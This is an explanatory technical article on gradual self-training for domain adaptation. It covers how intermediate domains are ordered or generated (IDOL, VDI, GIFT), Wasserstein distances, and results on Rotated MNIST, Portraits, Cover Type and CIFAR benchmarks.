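# Constructing intermediate domains for gradual self-training when no gradual sequence is given

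## What does gradual self-training need, and what can be missing?

In machine learning, domain adaptation means adapting a model trained under one set of conditions to work under another. The model first learns from the source domain, where every example is labelled with the correct answer. It is then used on the target domain, which has no labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give examples such as ageing sensors, changing road conditions around a self-driving car, and brain-machine interfaces whose neural signals can drift within a day. Labelling new data after every change is often impractical, so the model has to adapt from unlabelled examples.

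Gradual domain adaptation splits a large shift between source and target into small ones. The model adapts in turn to a series of intermediate domains, which are unlabelled data sets whose distributions change gradually from source to target. Gradual self-training is a popular algorithm for this. It is simple to run given an ordered series of these data sets, but in many applications nobody can supply one.

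### The update, one step at a time

Self-training starts from a model h and a set S of unlabelled examples. The model predicts a label for each example. These predictions are pseudo-labels, and a new model then trains on them as if they were true. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the operation as

ST(h, S) = the model f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x)), summed over all x in S,

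where the loss ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between the new model's prediction f(x) and the pseudo-label h(x). Gradual self-training applies the operation to one domain after another:

hₜ = ST(hₜ₋₁, Sₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, T.

Here h₀ is the model trained on the labelled source data, S₁ is the unlabelled domain nearest the source, and the last set in the series is the target data.

In one such run, the implementation of Kumar and colleagues trains a model to classify photographs of people as male or female. In the third step, the model h₂ labels 2,000 unlabelled photographs, and the algorithm discards the 200 on which h₂ is least confident. Training then continues for 20 passes over the other 1,800 and produces h₃, which labels the next 2,000 photographs. The algorithm uses no true labels after h₀, so if h₂ confidently mislabels a photograph, h₃ learns the mistake. Heidarizadeh, Awad and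 colleagues note in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that such errors can accumulate from round to round, especially when the shift is large.

Without hard labels and regularization, a model would learn nothing from its own pseudo-labels, because it already agrees perfectly with them. Hard labels each name a single class and discard how confident the model was. Regularization is a set of constraints which, in the theory, make the model keep a margin between its decision boundary and the data, so that the next small shift leaves most points on the correct side. Kumar and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn. On rotated digits, accuracy on the target was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with soft, probabilistic labels. On photographs, accuracy fell less, from 82.6% with both to 76.5% without regularization and 80.1% with soft labels.

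### One jump against many steps

The photographs come from Portraits, a collection of pictures of American high school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. Hairstyles, fashions, glasses and the curve of the lips change over the century. Kumar and colleagues sorted the images by year and used the first 2,000 (1905 to 1935) as the source, the next 14,000 (1935 to 1969) as intermediate data and the following 2,000 (1969 to 1973) as the target.

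A model trained on the source labels scored 98% on held-out photographs from the same years and 75% on the target. Self-training directly on the target raised target accuracy only to 77%, because the source model mislabels about a quarter of the target photographs and those errors become training data. Self-training on the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%, since each batch is similar enough to the previous one that most pseudo-labels are right.

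Most of the gain came from the order of the photographs rather than from the extra data. When Kumar and colleagues pooled all the intermediate and target photographs and self-trained on the pool, accuracy reached only about 79%. Gradual self-training still closed only half of the gap to the oracle classifier, which served as a ceiling with an accuracy of about 92%.

The same work contains the first theory of the method. Kumar and colleagues proved a bound on the final error under three conditions: each class moves between neighbouring domains by less than the model's margin, each domain admits a good classifier, and the class proportions stay fixed. The final error is then at most the sum of the source error and a term that shrinks with more data, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Under the same conditions, self-training directly on the target can produce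 a model that misclassifies every target example, even when the source model makes no mistakes on the source domain.

The Portraits dataset breaks one of these conditions, because the proportion of women in the photographs changes over the years. The exponential factor is pessimistic, and later work replaced it with a bound that grows with the length of the path between the domains.

### Measuring how far a domain has moved

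The theorem and most methods for constructing intermediate domains rely on a distance between distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand moves from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand can travel under any such plan.

Suppose the source has half its mass at 0 and half at 10, and the target has half at 1 and half at 13. One plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 13, distances of 1 and 3, which average 2. The other moves the mass at 0 to 13 and the mass at 10 to 1, distances of 13 and 9, which average 11. Mixtures of the two plans have averages in between, so the smallest average is 2, and that is the distance between the source and the target.

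This distance is called W₁. The general form, W_p, raises the length of each move to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root, so larger values of p give long moves more weight. In the example, W₂ is √5, or about 2.2. The limiting case, W∞, is the length of the longest move, here 3, and is the distance used in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues.

The choice of p matters more than it might appear. Let all the mass start at 0 and finish at 10, in ten steps. One route slides everything by 1 each time. Another leaves most of the mass where it is and sends a tenth of it straight from 0 to 10 each time. Per step, the two routes compare as follows:

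| Distance per step | Slide everything by 1 | Send a tenth the whole way |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 | 1 |
| W₂ | 1 | about 3.2 |
| W∞ | 1 | 10 |

The two routes are equally gradual by W₁, but Kumar and colleagues found with rotated digits that they are very different for self-training. They built 20 intermediate domains by mixing in a growing share of digits at the target angle, with none at angles in between. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, compared with 33.0% for a direct jump. A series of domains helps when most of the data move a little at each step, rather than a few examples moving a long way.

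The theorem measures the distance within each class separately and takes the larger value, which nobody can compute without labels. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about its own measure of shift, which also depends on the unknown labels. Anyone who constructs intermediate domains therefore uses a distance between unlabelled points and hopes that keeping it small also keeps the distance within each class small.

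### What can be missing

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) separates two assumptions behind gradual self-training, that samples from intermediate distributions exist and that each sample has an index, such as a year or an angle, showing how far it has shifted from the source. Recent methods still rely on both. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced FlowGDA in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. It needs an ordered chain of domains, and they list missing, unordered and abruptly changing domains among its limitations.

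Sometimes the intermediate data exist but their order is unknown. Photographs may have lost their dates, for example, or privacy rules may hide the dates. Chen and Chao (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, measured how this affects accuracy by dividing the intermediate data into domains at random. On rotated digits, accuracy was 39.5% with random domains and 87.9% with the true order, while the unadapted source model scored 31.9%. On Portraits the difference was much smaller, with 81.1% for random domains and 83.8% for the true order. The remedy would be to recover the order from the data themselves, which is the subject of "Can unordered data be sorted into a sequence?".

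In other applications the order is clear but the domains are few, with wide gaps between them. A hospital might have scans from two generations of machine and nothing from the years between. Each gap is then a large jump of its own, and the pseudo-labels get worse at every one. He and colleagues varied the number of given domains, those made of real collected data, and ran plain gradual self-training on them:

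| Given intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% | 40.5% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 67.6% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 77.4% | 82.0% | 67.7% |

Grouping data into fewer, larger domains does similar harm, even when no data are missing. When Chen and Chao doubled the size of each domain on rotated digits, which halved the number of steps, accuracy fell by 11%. The section "How does optimal transport choose the points in between?" covers filling the gaps with domains generated from the real ones on either side.

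The hardest case is the top row of the table, where only source and target exist. It may also be the most common. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) calls the assumption of unlabelled intermediate data often impractical in real-world settings. Without such data, every intermediate domain has to be generated, and no real data show which route the shift took. "What does mixing source and target features achieve?" covers the simplest method, and optimal transport also applies here. "Can a learned flow carry samples across with their labels?" and "Can intermediate images, graphs or structures be generated?" cover more elaborate generators. "When do two endpoints fail to determine the path?" covers the risk that all these methods share.

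### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four data sets, which *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses as its core set.

Rotated MNIST turns the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by increasing angles. Color-Shift MNIST instead raises the pixel values, from a range of 0 to 1 in the source to a range of 1 to 2 in the target. In both, the experimenter controls the shift and can produce a real domain at any point along it, so they are useful for checking whether a generated domain resembles the real one.

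Portraits and Cover Type are real datasets, each ordered by a proxy for the shift. Portraits is ordered by year, although two students photographed in the same year may differ a good deal in style. Cover Type describes forest locations with 54 features each, and the task is to predict the type of forest. Kumar and colleagues sorted it by distance to water and used the first 50,000 rows as the source, the next 400,000 as intermediate data and the last 50,000 as the target. Their gain from gradual self-training was 7.6 points on Cover Type, compared with 56 on rotated digits.

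These names hide different experiments. Rotated MNIST has at least the following versions:

| Work | Target angle | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 55 to 60 degrees | 5,000 for source training, 42,000 intermediate in groups of 2,000, 2,000 target |
| Chen and Chao | 55 to 60 degrees | 2,000 per domain |
| He and colleagues | 45 degrees | 50,000 source, the same 50,000 as target |

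*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds another version, with 4,000 source images and 4,000 target images rotated by 45 to 60 degrees. On Portraits, it leaves the 14,000 intermediate photographs unused, so the benchmark provides only the source and target domains.

The two versions differ most visibly in angle, but the reuse of images may matter as much. Each digit appears at exactly one angle in Kumar and colleagues' version, whereas in He and colleagues' version every source image has an exact rotated copy in the target. A transport plan could therefore find a perfect matching between the two domains, which is rarely possible with real data.

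Accuracies measured on different versions of a benchmark should not be ranked together, but some published comparisons do this. For Rotated MNIST, Huang and colleagues list plain gradual self-training at 83.8% and the generated-domain method of He and colleagues at 86.4%, a lead of 2.6 points. The first number matches the 60-degree regularization test of Kumar and colleagues, whose main experiment gave 87.9%. The second matches the 45-degree experiment of He and colleagues, in which the plain method scored 75.5% on the same four given domains, so the lead in that experiment was 10.9 points. On Cover Type, the table from Huang and colleagues puts the plain method ahead by 73.5% to 69.9%, although it trailed by 66.9% to 69.9% in He and colleagues' own runs.

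## Can unordered data be sorted into a sequence?

Chen and Chao built the Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL) for cases where the intermediate data exist but lie in one unsorted pool. It takes the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data, the pool and a chosen number of intermediate domains. It sorts the pool from source to target and cuts the sorted list into domains of equal size. Any gradual method can then run on these domains.

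Ideally, IDOL would pick the sequence that leads to the lowest error on the target. It can't search for that sequence directly, because measuring the error requires target labels, and testing each of the enormous number of possible sequences requires a full run of gradual self-training. IDOL therefore approximates the search in two stages. The coarse stage scores each example by its position between source and target. The fine stage regroups the examples, searching for groups on which a model can train without losing its ability to classify the previous group.

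### Scoring each example

Chen and Chao compared four coarse scores, of which classifier confidence is the simplest. The examples in the pool that the source model classifies most confidently become the first intermediate domain. The model self-trains on them, then selects the most confident of the remaining examples, and repeats this until the pool is empty. The score doesn't use the target data, so nothing directs the sequence towards them. Chen and Chao found that it favours examples that are easy to classify, which need not be the ones nearest the source. For instance, a round 0 looks much the same rotated by 50 degrees as by 5.

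Manifold distance scores each image using both source and target examples. The source model turns every image into a feature vector, and an algorithm called UMAP compresses the vectors to a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. The score is the distance to the nearest target example divided by the distance to the nearest source example. An image 6 units from the target and 2 from the source scores 3, and an image with those distances swapped scores 1/3.

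The domain discriminator is a neural network trained to output 1 for source examples and 0 for target examples. Its output on an example from the pool is that example's score. On Rotated MNIST, it trains only on digits at 0 to 5 degrees and at 55 to 60 degrees, and a digit at 30 degrees resembles neither group. Neural networks often give unreliable scores on inputs far from their training data, so the scores are least reliable in the middle of the sequence.

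Progressive training addresses that weakness by letting the source and target sets grow towards each other. With N examples in the pool and K rounds, round k runs as follows:

1. Train the discriminator to separate the source set from the target set.
2. Score every example still in the pool and rank the scores.
3. Move the N/2K examples with the highest scores into the source set, and record their final score as (2K − k)/2K.
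4. Move the N/2K examples with the lowest scores into the target set, and record their final score as k/2K.

With 14,000 photographs and 14 rounds, each round moves 500 photographs to each side. The first two batches receive scores of 27/28 and 1/28, and the last two both receive 14/28. Each round uses only the discriminator's most extreme scores, which are the most reliable. By the time the discriminator places the digits rotated by 30 degrees, its training sets should already contain digits at nearby angles. Chen and Chao ran 14 rounds on Portraits and 38 on Rotated MNIST.

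### Adapting forward and back

These scores place each example individually, but gradual self-training needs groups on which the current model's pseudo-labels are mostly right. The fine stage tests a candidate group by cycle-consistency. In translation, for example, cycle-consistency means that a sentence translated into another language and back should keep its meaning.

Let hₘ be the model already adapted to the current domain Sₘ, and let U be a candidate for the next domain. In the notation of the previous section, the test is

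hₘ₊₁ = ST(hₘ, U) (adapt forward),

h′ₘ = ST(hₘ₊₁, Sₘ) (adapt back),

disagreement = the average of ℓ(h′ₘ(x), hₘ(x)) over all x in Sₘ.

If U is close to Sₘ, most pseudo-labels on U are correct, so hₘ₊₁ is accurate and labels Sₘ well. If U is too far away, hₘ₊₁ learns from wrong labels and is likely to mislabel Sₘ, so h′ₘ disagrees with hₘ. The comparison uses no true labels.

Low disagreement does not guarantee a good next domain, since a group that closely resembles the current domain easily passes the test without bringing the model nearer to the target. Chen and Chao also point out that the test depends only on the current domain, so it can favour examples that preserve the model's accuracy but do not lead toward the target. They therefore start the fine stage from the coarse scores instead of from scratch.

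The test can also miss a complete failure. If two classes exchange places between Sₘ and U, the current model hₘ labels every example in U wrongly. The forward model learns those labels and reproduces exactly the labels that hₘ gave on Sₘ, so disagreement is zero.

Even with a usable test, IDOL cannot try every possible sequence. It searches greedily, choosing the domain after the source, fixing that choice and moving on to the next. A single domain might still mean choosing 2,000 photographs out of 14,000, so IDOL replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight qᵢ for each remaining example, which multiplies that example's contribution to the training loss. It then learns the weights with a technique called meta-reweighting:

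1. Copy hₘ and train the copy on the weighted pool, using the pseudo-labels from hₘ.
2. Label the current domain with the trained copy, and train the copy further on those labels.
3. Measure how far the result disagrees with hₘ on the current domain, and differentiate this disagreement with respect to each weight.
4. Raise the weights of examples that reduce the disagreement, lower the others, and set any negative weight to zero.

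After many repetitions, IDOL sorts the examples by weight and takes the top of the list as the next domain. The model self-trains on that domain, and the search starts again with the examples left in the pool. The greedy search never revises an early choice, even if a later step could have used the same examples better. It is also slower than scoring. On Portraits, choosing one domain took about 44 seconds on a single graphics card, while training a discriminator once took about 4 seconds.

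### Accuracy of the recovered orders

Chen and Chao ran gradual self-training along each coarse sequence, and again after the fine stage had refined it. Target accuracies were:

| Order of the intermediate data | Rotated MNIST | Rotated MNIST, refined | Portraits | Portraits, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real indexes (angle or year) | 87.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Random | 39.5% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
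| Classifier confidence | 45.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| Manifold distance | 72.4% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| Discriminator | 82.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| Progressive discriminator | 85.7% | 87.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

On Rotated MNIST, ordering the data by confidence did only 6 points better than a random order, while ordering it by scores based on both source and target did at least 32 points better. The progressive discriminator came within 2.2 points of the real angles without using any of them, and refinement closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

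The differences between the methods are much less clear on Portraits. Before refinement, the results for all six orders are within 4.5 points of one another, and the reported uncertainties range from 0.8 to 1.8 points. Chen and Chao also give 82.3% for the unrefined progressive discriminator in a second table, the same figure as for the ordinary discriminator. The evidence for progressive training therefore comes mainly from the rotated digits.

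Refinement improved every sequence, especially the worst ones. It added 18 points to the random order on Rotated MNIST but still left it 30 points below the refined progressive sequence, so the fine stage can repair a rough order only if the coarse stage has found one.

Chen and Chao tuned IDOL's settings on a validation set from the target domain. A user without target labels could not do this, so these accuracies may be somewhat optimistic for the situation IDOL addresses.

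IDOL's sequences were fairly stable. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the domain number it assigned to an example had an average variance of 1.12 on Rotated MNIST, which had about 19 domains, so an example typically moved by about one place. On Portraits, with about seven domains, the variance was 0.15. With only a quarter of the pool, the variances were similar, at 1.35 and 0.14.

### Why a real index can be improved

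In the top row of the table, rearranging the digits raised accuracy from 87.9% to 93.3%, even though they were already in order of their true angles.

The recorded angle is the rotation the experimenter applied, and handwritten digits do not all start upright. A 1 that leans 10 degrees and is then rotated another 20 looks like an upright 1 rotated by 30. Chen and Chao found visible slants among the supposedly unrotated digits and suggest that IDOL may recover the angle at which each digit appears.

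Years are an even less precise guide to the order. IDOL's refined order of the portraits had a correlation of 0.727 with the years, so the two orders agree broadly but differ for many individual photographs. The model's accuracy on the target rose and fell between steps when it adapted year by year, but climbed steadily and finished higher when it followed IDOL's sequence. Chen and Chao attribute this to style not changing in step with the calendar. For example, a student in 1950 with an old-fashioned haircut may fit better among the portraits of 1940.

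This explanation is plausible, but Chen and Chao present it as a hypothesis. Class balance, which the theory assumes to be constant, might also contribute. Since the share of women in Portraits changes over time, a discriminator could use a student's sex as a clue to the date and produce unbalanced domains. Chen and Chao measured balance as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, averaged over the domains, with 1 as the ideal. Refinement reduced this ratio from 1.33 to 1.23 on Rotated MNIST but only from 1.27 to 1.25 on Portraits, so better balance can hardly explain much of the gain on Portraits.

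### Partial orders, sparse data and outliers

Real collections are often partly organised. In the mildest case, the data is already grouped into the correct domains, and only their order is missing. Chen and Chao averaged the scores within each domain, sorted the domains by their averages, and recovered the original order perfectly. Errors in individual scores do little harm here because each average covers about 2,000 examples.

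IDOL can also refine domains that are too coarse. It ranks individual examples, so the user can divide the ranked list into smaller domains. On Rotated MNIST, doubling the size of each domain had lowered accuracy by 11%, and IDOL recovered the loss.

Missing data are harder to make up for. With only 30% of the intermediate examples, accuracy fell by 14% on Rotated MNIST and by 5% on Portraits, even though the remaining examples had correct indexes. Chen and Chao then added more examples with random indexes, which raised accuracy slightly on Portraits but lowered it further on Rotated MNIST. When IDOL assigned the indexes instead, accuracy rose on both data sets as more examples were added.

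A pool may also extend beyond the source and target. Chen and Chao widened the intermediate rotations to between −30 and 90 degrees while keeping the source near 0 and the target near 60. Accuracy was 77.0% along the given order and 81.3% after refinement, still well below the 87.9% without outliers. The coarse scores are poorly suited to detecting these outliers. A digit at 75 degrees looks much more like the target than the source, so a discriminator will put it at the target end of the sequence even though it lies past the target. Chen and Chao acknowledge that IDOL may include such examples and lose accuracy as a result.

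In their least controlled test, Chen and Chao adapted a classifier from CIFAR-10 to STL, two collections of small photographs of objects. The pool was STL's additional unlabelled set, which is drawn from the much larger ImageNet collection. This set was not designed to lie between the two domains, and it contains objects from unknown classes. Chen and Chao used the classifier's confidence to discard 80% of the images and sorted the rest into a short sequence.

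| Method | Accuracy on STL |
|---|---|
| Source model without adaptation | 76.6% |
| Self-training on the target, higher learning rate | 69.4% |
| Self-training on the target, lower learning rate | 75.1% |
| Self-training on the target and the pool together | 61.1% |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by confidence | 77.1% |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by IDOL | 78.1% |

IDOL improved on the source model by only 1.5 points, with an uncertainty of 0.4 on each figure. Pooling the same kind of data without an order, however, lost more than 15 points. The filter contributed to IDOL's result by removing most of the pool before IDOL sorted anything. Confidence seems more useful for deciding which images to leave out than for ordering the rest.

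### The implicit-curriculum hypothesis

IDOL assumes that self-training needs an explicit order. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* proposes instead that a pool containing intermediate examples is enough, because iterative self-training will find the order by itself. A model labels the pool, trains on the examples it labeled most confidently, and repeats. If confidence falls with distance from the source, the first round uses the nearest examples. Training on them raises the model's confidence on examples slightly farther away, which enter in the next round, and so on. The result would be an implicit curriculum, a progression from easy to hard examples that nobody has to specify.

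The same work tested the idea on a synthetic data set and found that a curriculum formed when intermediate examples were present. Without them, iterative self-training fell short, which motivated GIFT's generated samples, discussed in "What does mixing source and target features achieve?". Iterative self-training also improved accuracy on data with natural shifts when it ran on top of other adaptation methods, but this could happen even if the examples did not enter in order of their distance from the source.

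IDOL's confidence score comes close to a direct test of the hypothesis, since it repeatedly adapts the latest model to the most confident examples left in the pool. Ordering by confidence was only slightly better than a random order on Rotated MNIST. On Portraits it scored 1.8 points lower than a random order, although the uncertainties overlap. Self-training on the pooled digits without any order reached 38.0%, only 5 points better than ignoring the intermediate data.

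IDOL uses a confidence score to assign each example to one domain, then removes that example from the pool. Iterative self-training can instead return to an example and label it again after the model has improved, which might correct some early mistakes.

A more basic reason for the conflict may be that the shift is not the only thing that makes an example hard. The implicit curriculum works only if the shift is the main cause of low confidence, and a synthetic data set can be designed so that it is. Among real digits, confidence also depends on the class and the handwriting, so the most confident batch can contain digits at every angle, much like a random sample. On present evidence, the hypothesis describes simple shifts reasonably well, but using it in place of an index is risky when examples differ in many other ways.

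Methods based on confidence are still used. *Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) clusters the target data and starts with the clusters whose images are matched most closely to text by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared feature space. The order therefore runs from easy to hard within the target data and may not follow the shift from the source.

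*Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* (2025) addresses the case where the source data are no longer available, so one cannot train a discriminator on them. It compares the predictions of the frozen source model with those of a copy adjusted to the target. Training starts with the images on which the two models agree, because these probably lie where the domains overlap. Like IDOL's better scores, this score at least depends on both domains.

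*Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks of connected points. It forms each new domain by selecting additional points and reducing the weight of earlier ones, aiming to keep the pseudo-labels accurate at every step.

The order still matters with better adaptation methods. Huang and colleagues found that randomly shuffling the domains reduced FlowGDA's accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 97.0% to 92.8%, and they suggest estimating an order first when the given one is noisy.

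### Inferring an index for whole domains

Some data arrive in groups, such as one per hospital or region, with no record of how the groups relate. A known index is valuable in such cases. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (Wang, He and Katabi, 2020) used continuous indexes such as a patient's age and outperformed earlier adaptation methods on synthetic and medical data.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Indexing Variational Bayes*, asked whether a model could infer the index when nobody had recorded one. Their method, VDI, gives each example a local index u and each domain a global index β. A separate vector z carries the information that the classifier uses. For an input x with label y, the best indexes are those that

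maximise I(x; u, β, z) + I(y; z), subject to I(β; z) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constraint removes information about the domain index from z, while the second term preserves information about the label there. The first term requires u, β and z together to preserve the input, so the domain information that z can't contain should end up in the indexes u and β.

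Under this definition alone, an index of pure noise also reaches the maximum if z is an exact copy of the input, and Xu and colleagues use this trivial case in one of their proofs. VDI's training discourages that solution by requiring the local index alone to reconstruct the input. It also trains a discriminator to guess the domain from z while training the encoder to make the guess fail.

The global indexes come from comparing whole domains:

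1. Compute the local index of every example and group the results by domain.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of groups with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance W₁.
3. Place each domain as a point in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible.
4. Pass each point through a neural network to obtain the final index.

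The inferred indexes were often meaningful. In a data set of monthly temperatures from 48 American states, they tracked latitude and longitude, although VDI had used neither in training. Xu and colleagues then adapted a forecasting model from six western states to the other 42. The mean squared error was 2.50 with VDI and 4.58 without adaptation, and every competing method did worse than not adapting. On a synthetic set of 30 domains arranged in a circle, VDI reached 94.3% accuracy and the best alternative 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. VDI's advantage was much smaller on photographs of cars, at 43.9% against 42.8%. *Bayesian Domain Adaptation with Gaussian Mixture Domain-Indexing* extends the approach by letting the indexes form several clusters, with the number determined from the data.

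VDI needs data already divided into domains, whereas IDOL starts from ungrouped examples. VDI also uses its indexes to remove differences between domains from the classifier's features, not to order the domains for step-by-step training.

Such an index gives each domain a position, but turning it into a sequence would also require choosing a route through the domains. The car photographs formed 30 domains that differed in year of manufacture and camera viewpoint, and their inferred indexes had two dimensions. Domains with the same year or the same viewpoint had similar indexes, and front views lay close to rear views. A gradual method going from new cars seen from the front to old cars seen from the side could change the year first, the viewpoint first, or both together.

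## What does mixing source and target features achieve?

When there are no intermediate data to sort, the simplest way to make some is to average source and target examples. GIFT (Gradual Interpolation of Features toward Target) averages their features inside a neural network. Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues proposed it in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* for targets that contain too few easy examples for an implicit curriculum to form.

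The early layers of the network turn a source example and a target example into feature vectors. GIFT combines the two vectors as

z = (1 − λ) z_source + λ z_target,

where λ is the target's share of the mixture. Raising λ from 0 to 1 in small steps gives a series of generated domains that starts at the source and ends at the target. GIFT never produces an image to go with z, because the later layers of the network can classify the vector directly.

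### The algorithm

GIFT keeps two copies of the network, a teacher that assigns labels and a student that learns from them. Both start as the model trained on the source. For each value of λ, GIFT repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. Draw a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples.
2. Compute the source features with the student and the target features with the teacher.
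3. Pair each source example with a target example and mix their features.
4. Label each mixture with the later layers of the teacher.
5. Rank the mixtures by confidence, which is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest class scores, and keep only the top of the ranking.
6. Train the student on the mixtures that remain.

The student then replaces the teacher, λ increases, and the steps repeat. This is gradual self-training with mixtures in place of real intermediate data.

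Abnar and colleagues left the true source labels out of this phase of GIFT's training because the same input may belong to different classes in the source and target domains. They mixed source and target features at the input, the first convolutional layer and the layer above it. Features this early in a network are still close to pixels, so many of the mixtures resemble double exposures.

### One update in two dimensions

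Suppose each example has two features, and the teacher uses the first as its score for class A and the second as its score for class B. With λ at 0.5, three pairs give the following mixtures:

| Source features | Target features | Mixture | Teacher's label | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0.5) | A | 2.5 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 5) | (1, 4.5) | B | 3.5 |
| (1, 3) | (3, 4) | (2, 3.5) | B | 1.5 |

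If GIFT keeps the most confident two thirds of the mixtures, it drops the one at (2, 3.5). The student then learns to label (3, 0.5) as A and (1, 4.5) as B. After training on enough batches, the student becomes the teacher and λ rises, for example to 0.55, which moves the first mixture from (3, 0.5) to (2.9, 0.55).

The filter was useful here if the target example at (3, 4) is really an A. In that case, the teacher mistakes it for a B, scoring it 3 for A and 4 for B, and pairs it with a source B. The mixture's label stays B at every λ from 0 to 1, and the gap shrinks only from 2 to 1, so neither the label nor the gap reveals the mistake. This is label switching, in which a generated sample starts in one class and ends up among target examples of another. A less strict filter would have let it through.

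### Choosing the pairs

Abnar and colleagues tried three ways of pairing examples. Random pairing ignores labels. Label-based pairing matches each source example with a random target example that has the same label, according to the teacher's pseudo-labels. Optimal transport pairing uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to match a whole batch, approximately minimizing the overall differences in features and labels between paired examples. The section "How does optimal transport choose the points in between?" explains the theory behind such matchings.

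Random pairing did worse than the other two. With ten equally common classes, only a tenth of random pairs share a class. In the example above, pairing the source A at (4, 0) with the target B at (2, 5) gives (3, 2.5) at λ = 0.5, which the teacher labels A by a narrow margin. At λ = 0.6 the mixture is (2.8, 3), which the teacher labels B. Such mixtures fill the empty region between the classes, where gradual self-training needs to keep its decision boundary, and their labels depend on exactly where the current boundary lies.

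Label-based and cost-based pairing gave similar results. The published scores come from cost-based pairing, but Abnar and colleagues conclude that label-based pairing, which needs less computation, is good enough in practice. Whether paired examples share a label therefore seems to matter more than how close their features are.

Both methods rely on pseudo-labels that may be mostly wrong at first. On the rotated-photograph benchmark below, the source model mislabels 62% of the target images, so a similar share of the first pairs would join different classes. GIFT can probably tolerate this because a mixture with λ at 0.05 is almost entirely source, so the class of the target example hardly affects it. By the time the target dominates the mixtures, the teacher has adapted several times and relabelled the target examples. Some mistakes, like the one at (3, 4), survive all those rounds.

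Other work on mixing supports choosing pairs by label. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) found that selective mixing, such as mixing examples with the same label from different domains, worked better than random mixing. Its method used true labels for both examples in each pair, but GIFT has no true labels for target examples.

### Where the mixtures land

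Even a well-matched pair can produce a misleading mixture. *GenLabel* (2022) studied manifold intrusion, in which a mixture of two classes lands on real examples of a third, and found that leaving out such mixtures raised accuracy on various real data sets. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) favours mixing examples that are close together, because the midpoint of two distant examples from the same class can lie outside the region that class occupies.

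The middle of GIFT's path is probably the most prone to intrusion. *inversedMixup* (2026) turned mixed text embeddings back into sentences and used a language model to judge them. Intrusion was more common the more evenly two sentences were mixed.

It is less clear how often this intrusion happens in image features. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how far mixtures lay from the nearest example of any uninvolved class on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for every mixing method. The suggested reason is that real data occupy only a tiny part of the feature space, so most mixtures fall in the empty space between classes. That would make intrusion rare, but the teacher would then be labelling points far from its training data.

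Averaging also makes each class more compact than it would be in a real intermediate domain. If the two members of a pair are independent draws from domains with equal spread, their midpoint has half the variance of either one, so the generated domain halfway along the path has tighter classes with wider gaps between them. This makes the pseudo-labels easier to get right, but it may leave the student poorly prepared for the full spread of the target.

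### Results on altered photographs

Abnar and colleagues tested GIFT on versions of CIFAR-10 whose target images they had rotated, scaled, shifted sideways or blurred. The rotated version runs from 0 to 5 degrees in the source to 55 to 60 degrees in the target, and the other versions start from unaltered images. The baseline was iterative self-training on the target data. Target accuracies after 1,000 training steps were:

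| Target images | Source model | One round of self-training | Iterative self-training | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 38.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| Scaled | 55.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| Shifted by 0 to 100% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 80.8% | 85.9% |
| Shifted by 50 to 100% | 26.2% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Blurred | 35.1% | 35.5% | 31.1% | 54.5% |

GIFT's largest gain over iterative self-training, 23.4 points, came on the blurred images. These all have the same degree of blur, so iterative self-training had no mildly blurred images to start from, and it ended below the unadapted model. When the shifts range from 0 to 100% of the maximum, the target includes easy images, and GIFT led by only 5.1 points. These results fit the idea that GIFT supplies the intermediate examples that the target lacks.

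However, the two methods also differed in how often they replaced the teacher. GIFT did so 20 times within the 1,000 steps and iterative self-training only 5 times, so GIFT also refreshed its labels more often. Further runs suggest that more updates would not have let iterative self-training catch up. When Abnar and colleagues varied the number of updates with the total training fixed, both methods improved up to a point, after which iterative self-training deteriorated and GIFT levelled off. When they instead allowed 100 training steps for every update, more updates helped GIFT on every data set but lowered the accuracy of iterative self-training on the blurred images.

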